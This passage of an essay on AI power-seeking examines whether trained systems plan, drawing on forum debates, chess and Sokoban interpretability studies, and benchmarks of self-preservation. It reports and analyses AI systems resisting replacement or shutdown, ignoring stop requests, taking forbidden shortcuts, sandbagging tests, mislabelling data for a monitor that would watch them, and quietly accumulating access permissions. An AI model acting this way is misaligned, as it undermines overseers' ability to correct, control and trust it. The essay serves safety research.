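Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went further than Barnett in a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. He argued that heuristics alone can achieve any level of performance, even if adding search would improve it further.

Another commenter replied with a game. It starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds either A or B, and a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version designed to be unpredictable to anyone who hasn't computed it. The player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices, about half win. A player who can compute hashes in advance needs to try about two sequences to find a winning one. A player who relies on experience will win about half the time, because there is no pattern to learn.

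Shah accepted this and restricted his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he didn't yet know how to define. The game shows that some tasks require search, or a memorised table of what a search would find. But people are much more predictable than hashes. For instance, they tend to approve requests that look routine, and a policy could learn to exploit that without working out anyone's reaction in advance. Taking control from people probably requires more search than driving a car and less than the hash game, but nobody in the exchange had a way to say how much.

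In a separate discussion, Shah said that powerful AI systems could plan very far ahead even if they were bundles of heuristics, because he is one and can do it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a dangerous system to contain a separate search module or a neatly written objective. But the objection still applies to reactive policies. When Shah thinks about where he wants to be in ten years, he compares predicted consequences, so he is planning, however his brain does it.

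### Learned ways of adapting

Demski had a counterargument to his own reassurance about mesa-controllers. Researchers had reported that some agents trained by reinforcement learning kept improving at new tasks after their weights were frozen. Demski first took this as a sign that training had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network. Such an algorithm is more worrying than a set of thermostat-like rules because it could adapt to new situations and produce "novel, clever behavior".

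Shah was unimpressed because the tasks were bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown rewards. Any good policy will base its choice on the rewards the levers have given so far, just as a network that plays Pong uses the ball's position. Demski then decided that the result was only weak evidence for optimisation inside networks, though thinking it over still made him expect such problems to be more common.

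A simple policy can adapt in this way. Suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and their positions change from game to game. A policy could stay with a lever that has just paid and switch if it hasn't. In the long run it will spend 80% of its time on the better lever and win on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its turns, compared with 50% for choosing at random. It only needs to store its last choice and the result, and it can produce sequences of presses that never occurred in training without predicting anything.

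Whether this counts as learning doesn't matter to the objection. Training reinforced a rule for responding to failure, so applying the rule again can lead to new behaviour. A delivery robot with a rule like "if one way of covering the switch fails, try another" would be much harder to stop than one that can only use trolleys. This refutes the premise that a reactive policy can only repeat itself, but it barely weakens the premise that a takeover must work the first time, because an attempt has to fail before the rule changes what the system does.

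### Plans from other people and from training

A system can get a plan that is new to it from others who have already worked it out. In a discussion he started about search in neural networks, Ivan Vendrov argued that people succeed mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because they are especially good at search. Another participant replied that no bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine without a long process of trial and error. But most people who have built a steam engine worked from somebody else's design.

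The same goes for fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers. A reactive policy that had learned one of these methods from written accounts could carry out a long sequence of steps it had never tried, and it would be more likely to succeed the first time because others had already done the trial and error. Training can also supply plans when a network learns to copy a planner's moves. Demski remarked that a circuit that reproduces a searching agent's policy without doing any search would be "exactly as concerning" as the agent.

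A plan copied from elsewhere can be long, but it may fail when people respond to it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and people can react in any of three ways after each one. They will have reacted 19 times before the last step, so a table with a separate reply for every possible history needs 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, entries for that step alone. But if the right action depends only on the present situation, and only 50 situations can arise, 50 rules are enough. The hide-and-seek agents learned to deal with opponents who responded, but only after training against them for a very long time. Copied plans therefore show that a reactive system can carry out long sequences, but it still has difficulty when people respond in ways that the original planner didn't anticipate and the training data didn't cover.

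### The cost of search

Kool (2018) notes that planning inevitably takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, a complete search ten steps ahead has to consider ten billion sequences, while a reactive policy makes ten decisions over the same steps.

Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) concludes from this that ordinary training will tend not to produce networks that search. Programmers like search because they can write it as a short program, even if it runs slowly. A network in training has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues agree that penalising running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit,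 such as solving randomly generated mazes.

This also suggests an answer to Kokotajlo's question about human evolution. A genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution had to favour compact methods that work in many situations, and search is one of them. Training sets each of a network's weights directly, so it is under much less pressure to favour compact methods. One reader thought the essay overestimated this difference, and doubted that anything could match human abilities without searching.

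None of this refutes a premise of the objection. Search uses extra resources, which is a reason to expect many trained systems to be reactive. That makes it more important to know what reactive systems can do, but it doesn't extend their reach. It may even support the objection. If dangerous power-seeking does require search, a lab that trains systems on long and unfamiliar tasks encourages search despite the extra resources it uses.

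### Small gains that need no long plan

The remaining reply is that dangerous power-seeking may not require a long sequence of actions. A system could gain power in many small steps, each useful on its own. Suppose a company uses AI agents that sometimes ask for extra access to its files in order to finish a task, and that training rewarded them for finishing. Together they gain 10 new permissions a week, and administrators revoke 5% of all the extra permissions each week. The number the agents hold will rise towards 10/0.05 = 200. No agent has to think further ahead than its present task. The agents also don't have to succeed the first time, because an agent loses almost nothing when a request is refused.

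This reply defeats the first two premises for gradual gains in power, though not for a sudden takeover. It also depends more than the other replies on how people behave. If the administrators revoked half of the extra permissions each week, the total would level off at 20. People are also more likely to notice a problem that grows slowly. In the discussion about long-term planning, another participant suggested that heuristics for misleading people would at first bring only short-term gains, which would give people time to respond. Shah broadly agreed, and expected developers to fix such problems as they appeared or to start again with a new system. That expectation is reasonable for behaviour that looks like a fault, but an agent that asks for access and then finishes its work looks like a good employee, and the administrators may see no reason to refuse it.

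## What neural networks achieve without explicit search, and signs of planning inside them

Chess is a good test of the objection that a system without planning can't achieve distant goals. A game lasts dozens of moves and soon reaches a position nobody has played before, and the opponent tries to make every plan fail. A program can search through possible continuations before it moves, or a neural network can choose a move directly from the position. Researchers can therefore measure how much weaker a player becomes without search.

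### Grandmaster ratings without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without trying out any replies.

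The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs, whose ratings aren't directly comparable with the 2895:

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
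|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, outputs a probability for each move directly, and it played about as well as the network that scores every legal move. This matters because scoring every legal move could itself count as comparing consequences. Search still makes a large difference. Leela's network alone was rated 566 points below the full engine, so by the usual rating formula it would score about 4% of the points in games between them.

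The network's characteristic failures arise because its only input is the current position. It has no record of earlier positions, so it may repeat them by accident and draw the game. It also switches between ways of winning when it is far ahead. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the network rates a mate in three moves and a mate in five equally. In one game, a smaller version of the network had a mate in three available but started on a mate in five. Nothing committed it to that route on the next turn, and repeatedly switching routes can turn a won game into a draw or even a loss.

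Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to work around this. If the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the move that Stockfish ranked highest. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects some search, though only in nearly won positions. Against other programs on Lichess, the rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this rating may be lower because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

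The network's ability also depends partly on search, because Stockfish searched to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. However, the network does more than replay stored plans. It plays well against opponents who respond to its moves, in positions that were not in its training data, where we would expect a copied plan to fail. These positions still come from the same game with the same rules, and they resemble the millions in the training data. The experiment doesn't test how such a network would perform in a kind of situation that Stockfish had never encountered.

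More recent networks have also learned from players that search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network of 191 million parameters trained on Leela's data. Versions of Leela that combine this network with search have won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish competed. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out a weakness of such training. The games come from a player that searches, but a network playing without search is weaker and reaches different positions. The remedy is to have the network play against itself without search and reward it for winning. It then learns from its own results, though it starts with what it learned from search.

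### Future moves inside a chess network

A network without search might still have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network without any search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, since simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough for these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The knight's move doesn't involve h4, so if information about h4 affects whether the network moves the knight, the network is probably looking ahead.

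The network has 15 layers of processing and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. This let Jenner and colleagues use a technique called activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record its numbers.
2. They run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, in which the network prefers a different move but the weaker version hardly changes its output.
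3. They run the puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered position.

If the output changes a lot, that square held information the network needed. At the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

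They also found a connection that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. The connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. It predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

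Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along only one line of play, but planning, as defined here, also requires comparing several. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies strongly with the position.

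Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler, more interpretable units and traced which units affected the probability of each candidate move. For the two most likely moves, the sets of important units overlapped by only 7% on average. Switching off a unit that mattered for one move strongly affected later units for that move but had little effect on those for the other. The network apparently works on several candidate moves in parallel and then chooses between them, which is most of what planning requires. But a separate pathway for each move doesn't have to involve predicting what the move leads to, so this evidence is useful mainly alongside the evidence of look-ahead.

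### A Sokoban agent that follows planted plans

The strongest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, analyses an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of it. The agent's network has a memory and three layers, and it runs through the layers three times before each action.

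Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, such as the direction the agent will next push a box off a given square, if it ever does. They trained probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for each square. These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Over a whole level, the predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets.

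These routes appeared gradually, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate. In some levels the agent began with a tempting but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These replacements are their main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and that evidence consists of examples instead of measurements.

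They then planted plans of their own. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. Each probe had learned a pattern of numbers for each fact. Bush and colleagues added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Patterns from untrained probes served as a comparison. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

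| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the patterns don't merely accompany the agent's behaviour; changing them changes what it does many steps later.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Parts of its memory hold a map of the board for each direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. Learned weights extend each route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Where routes conflict, the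 one with the higher values suppresses the other. Repeatedly wiping the stored values from these maps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for wiping the rest of the memory.

In the same work, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent's existing planning reach further by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. Longer routes then no longer faded before they were complete, and the agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, solved a level of 40 by 40.

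Each step of this process follows a simple local rule, such as "if the route goes right here, it probably goes right on the next square too". That supports Carlsmith's view that finding simple rules inside a system doesn't settle whether it plans. But both networks process the board square by square, which suits this kind of route-finding. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more conventional network and in a version of Pac-Man, but say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is an open question.

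### When a predictable future is not a plan

A system's next actions can be predictable from its internal numbers even if it doesn't plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though counting in twos requires no plan. They therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation shapes the words that come before it.

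Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The smallest, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and it did worse when they switched off its internal units for the planned word. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but strengthening the same kind of unit made them succeed much more often. These models had the beginnings of a planning mechanism, but it only sometimes showed in their behaviour.

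The models did little more than plan one word ahead when they had to finish rhyming couplets. They often selected a rhyme early, but even the large models seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports similar results from probes of a language model that moves around a grid. The best probes correctly predicted the model's next action 66% of the time and all of its next seven actions about 4% of the time, compared with 0.006% for guessing among four directions. The drop from 66% to 4% is smaller than it looks, since a probe that got each step right 63% of the time would get seven in a row about 4% of the time.

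### What a general agent must know

Researchers have looked inside very few networks, so it would be useful to infer what an agent must contain from what it can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model, which they define as knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

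The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the current state, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem applies to any agent that meets this condition, regardless of how it was built or whether it plans.

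If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, the agent's policy then determines P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if an agent achieves goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent would, its world model's estimate of an event with probability 0.5 is off by at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its world model must be, even if it often fails.

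The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot will push it ten times. The robot's goal is for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of these by its first move. If r is 6, "at most" has a 35% chance and "more than" has 65%, so a perfect agent picks "more than". If r is 7, "at most" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who knows only that the robot switches at 7 can work out that the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, making the estimate less exact.

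Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random, although the world model extracted from a partly random agent is less accurate. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents than the original required.

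However, containing a world model is different from planning with it, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only the former. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. Someone who queried it enough times could extract all the probabilities, but looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison. The system itself might not be able to use the information. Even so, the theorem undermines one reason for confidence in reactive systems, that they know too little about the world to plan. A general enough policy contains the information, and whether the system uses it depends on what else training has produced.

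The theorem is less informative about shutdown. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes cases where the agent can be switched off for good. It also allows large relative errors for rare events. For the same agent as before, the estimated probability of an event that happens once in a thousand steps can be off by about 0.006, six times the true value, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The theorem does not apply to the delivery robot, because the robot has only one goal.

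### Habits that override look-ahead

Other findings show competent networks relying on shallow rules. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, a move that a program searching even one move ahead would find. Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher probability, 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the problem to units that gave too much weight to defence.

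Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its processing were cut off after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

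The later layers had replaced the right move with a safer one. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. The search that produced its training data would have strongly favoured the right move in almost all of these puzzles, so its training doesn't explain the errors in any simple way. The network had apparently learned a preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games, and applied it in positions where a safe move was wrong.

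Leela's network seems to contain both planning and habit, as animals do in Daw and colleagues' theory, and habit sometimes overrides a correct plan. Other networks may have no plan to override. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no general method.

### Planning as a property of each network

Researchers therefore have to check whether a particular network plans, even if its makers call it "model-free" or "searchless". Planning can also be a matter of degree. A network may look two moves ahead or seven, consider one line of play or several, and follow its plan in some positions but not in others.

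This makes chess an awkward test of the reach objection. The searchless networks clearly handle long games in unfamiliar positions, but at least one of the strongest looks ahead internally. Nobody has established whether Ruoss and colleagues' network does the same, though Jenner and colleagues think it may. If it doesn't look ahead, learned responses reach much further than the objection allows, and if it does, people who expected a searchless network to be reactive were wrong. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that a system can't reach far because nobody gave it a planner, and the assumption gets riskier as systems take on longer and more varied tasks.

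A network that plans doesn't necessarily plan to gain power. The Sokoban agent plans routes for boxes, and nobody has found anything in it that represents being switched off. But researchers could use the same methods on agents that disable their off switches. They could train probes to predict whether an agent will be interrupted later in an episode, then alter the representation the probes find so that the agent expects no interruption. If the agent stopped going to the button that disables the switch, that would show it had been going there because it predicted an interruption. Going to the button anyway would suggest a habit.

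## Language models with and without written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its network takes in all the text so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training has already fixed the network's weights, so each token comes from a learned reaction to the text before it.

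Unlike the game-playing networks, the model also reacts to what it has just written. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If such a model controlled a third delivery robot, it might write out a comparison of driving on and pushing the trolley, then decide to push, which would be planning even though every word came from a learned reaction.

The written plan may still not affect what the robot does. The network could favour the trolley from the start and then produce reasons for it. So if a model writes about avoiding shutdown and then avoids it, we don't know whether the behaviour depended on the writing. A better test is to give the same model the same task with its reasoning removed or cut short. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the writing. If it persists, written planning isn't necessary for it, though the network may still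 plan internally, as some chess networks seem to.

### Turning the reasoning off

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) made several comparisons of this kind in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models to decide on software upgrades in 1,000 scenarios, each presented twice. The model played the deployed system the first time and its proposed replacement the second. The benchmark scores given in a scenario were the same both times, and the replacement's average was always higher than the deployed system's, by up to 5 percentage points.

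A model that considers only the scores should choose the same system in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model kept the old system when playing the old one and chose the new system when playing the new one.

| Model | What changed | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off or on | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low or high effort | 69.8% | 37.9% |
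| Qwen3-30B | Instruct or Thinking version | 76.6% | 33.2% |

At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 54.8%, between its other two results. The first two rows are the better evidence because they compare a network with itself. The two versions of Qwen3-30B had different training, and the Thinking version's rate varied a lot between runs.

These models favoured themselves roughly twice as often when they wrote less. The rate should have fallen if they favoured themselves because they had worked out in writing that survival was useful. The behaviour evidently doesn't require a long written plan, though the comparison doesn't eliminate written reasoning, because a model with its thinking turned off can still put a few sentences of argument into its answer.

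It is less clear that the rate measures self-preservation. A model that chose at random would score 25%, since there are four equally likely pairs of verdicts. A model that argued for whichever side it was given would score 100% without favouring survival as such. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. The verdicts models gave as candidates mostly agreed with those they gave as outsiders, but in the most biased models, the verdicts given as deployed systems did not. This suggests resistance to replacement and not just self-promotion. It doesn't rule out that a model was arguing for its assigned side, because such a model, as the candidate, would also agree with the outsider whenever the outsider preferred the upgrade.

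Reasoning may also lower the rate by helping a model recognise a test. When Migliarini and colleagues added a sentence saying the scenario was an evaluation, the rate for the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the Instruct version hardly changed. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered the Thinking version's rate to 3.2%, but the Instruct version's was still 32.1%.

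Reasoning also does not explain most of the differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.8% without it, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.4% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but in a test with real benchmark results it often agreed to be replaced by weaker models. A low rate can therefore come from deference as well as from good judgement.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports one case with the opposite result. Models answered multiple-choice questions about being switched off, such as whether they are okay with being unplugged because a better assistant exists. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71–72% at every reasoning length. OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning users can't turn off completely, rose from 72% at low effort to 76%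 at high effort.

Gema and colleagues picked out this set of questions because it had the clearest trends. Most of their other safety questions gave flat or noisy results, so the fall in one model is weak evidence of a general effect. The questions also measure a model's stated attitude to shutdown, which may differ from what it would do.

The answers suggest that both results could be true if reasoning mainly moves a model away from its first trained response, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having a sense of self-preservation, which reads like a stock answer from training. With a long reasoning budget, it wrote of "a deep reluctance", though it often questioned whether such a preference was real. For the Qwen models in the upgrade scenarios, the first response was to defend the assigned role.

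### InstrumentalEval

Yufei He and colleagues built the benchmark InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each response contains the behaviour being tested.

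In one task, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must describe its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The conference is fictional and the model has no tools, so the benchmark scores what the model writes rather than what it does. The wording of the prompt also strongly encourages a devious answer.

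Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the benchmark on three versions of Qwen3 at two sizes. The Base version has learned only to predict text, the Instruct version has also learned to follow instructions, and the Thinking version has learned to reason at length. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with a short passage that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. These are the shares of usable responses that the judge counted as instrumental:

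| Version | Encouraged | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

When Hoscilowicz encouraged the behaviour, the Thinking model had a higher rate than the Instruct model at the smaller size and a lower rate at the larger size. Reasoning therefore had no consistent effect here, while a few sentences in the prompt could change the rate by more than 70 points. The Base models had no training for reward, yet most of their usable responses counted as instrumental when the prompt encouraged it. Human writing alone seems to teach a model how to write such responses.

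#### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used InstrumentalEval to follow one model through its training. OLMo-3-7B-Think is an open model whose makers released copies saved at many points along the way. After learning to predict text, it went through three further stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers.
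2. Preference optimisation, which made preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checked its answers to problems such as mathematics and coding, and rewarded correct ones.

Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a response as instrumental if it scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a second judge.

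| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

Much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The intervals are wide because a single task changes the rate by 1.3 points, but every checkpoint was tested on the same tasks, which makes the fall from the first checkpoint to the last easier to trust. Thirteen tasks produced an instrumental response after supervised fine-tuning but not at the end, and only three changed in the other direction. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two points.

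The peak at step 200 is much less certain. The judges agreed on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at the peak. If two judges each flagged 46% of responses at random, they would agree on

0.46² + 0.54² ≈ 0.50

or half of them, so the real judges did little better than chance at the point where the rate was highest. At the final checkpoint, the same calculation gives 79%, compared with an actual 88%.

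The response limit could also have lowered the rate by itself. Alparslan and colleagues stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that before they reach an answer. If the model wrote longer reasoning late in training, the judges may have seen more unfinished reasoning and fewer decisions.

If the fall is real, it fits the idea of selection by training. A program that checks sums gives no extra reward for avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, so we wouldn't expect this training to strengthen either tendency. The result may not hold for a model trained on long tasks where extra access or computing power increases reward. It also doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because every checkpoint could reason in writing.

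### Agents with tools

Agents that can run commands provide better evidence about behaviour, but the main studies of them vary the situation and don't compare the same agents with reasoning on and off.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted a request to stop into recordings of software work and observed what the agent did next. The agent could check a signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. Agents failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials in the three collections. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

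Many of these failures don't look like the result of a plan to survive. In one collection, 52% of the non-compliant responses included no reason. In separate runs without the signature check, agents failed to comply in 502 of about 4,200 responses, and in 385 of those they continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. An agent trained to finish tasks might do this by habit. A text predictor might also do it in the middle of a long record of commands, where the most likely next entry is another command.

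Other agents did give reasons, usually related to the task. When a request to stop included a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, Kimi K3 treated the request as a deadline and wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Agents complied most often when the request included notice that someone had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish.

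In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the role of usefulness more directly. They gave ten models office-style computer tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking budget credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts were standard examples of instrumental convergence, such as interfering with a shutdown, and others were ordinary rule-breaking. Software checked the models' actions and recorded the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

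| Condition | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

Telling the agents that the task was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, but they took it only once when it was useless. Their behavior therefore depended mainly on whether the shortcut would help. The maze agents, by contrast, kept collecting keys after they had enough for every chest.

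These agents might have worked out in writing that the shortcut would help. In 83 cases the records supported the reading that the agent took a shortcut to further its task, and in 78 of those the agent's text linked the shortcut to the task. In 74 the agent had tried the official route first. But a trained response can also depend on whether a shortcut is useful, if the agent can see signs that it is. For example, an agent can follow the rule "when the approved method fails, try another one" without comparing outcomes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

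#### Threats to the agent and threats to the task

In the studies so far, avoiding shutdown usually helps the agent finish its task. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish behavior that protects the agent from behavior that protects its task. They had 15 models talk with a simulated person and make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion or report their own faults. They counted anything from a protest to an outright refusal as self-preservation, and found it in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those episodes, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

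Some of their scenarios came in matched versions that differed only in who would bear the cost:

| Decision | Agent would lose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | 24% (a high score means deletion) | 5% (the score changes nothing) |
| Mislabel data used to train a lie detector | 21% (it will monitor the agent) | 7% (it will monitor someone else) |
| Protect a service from a cost cut | 51% (the service is the agent) | 64% (the service is an ordinary tool) |

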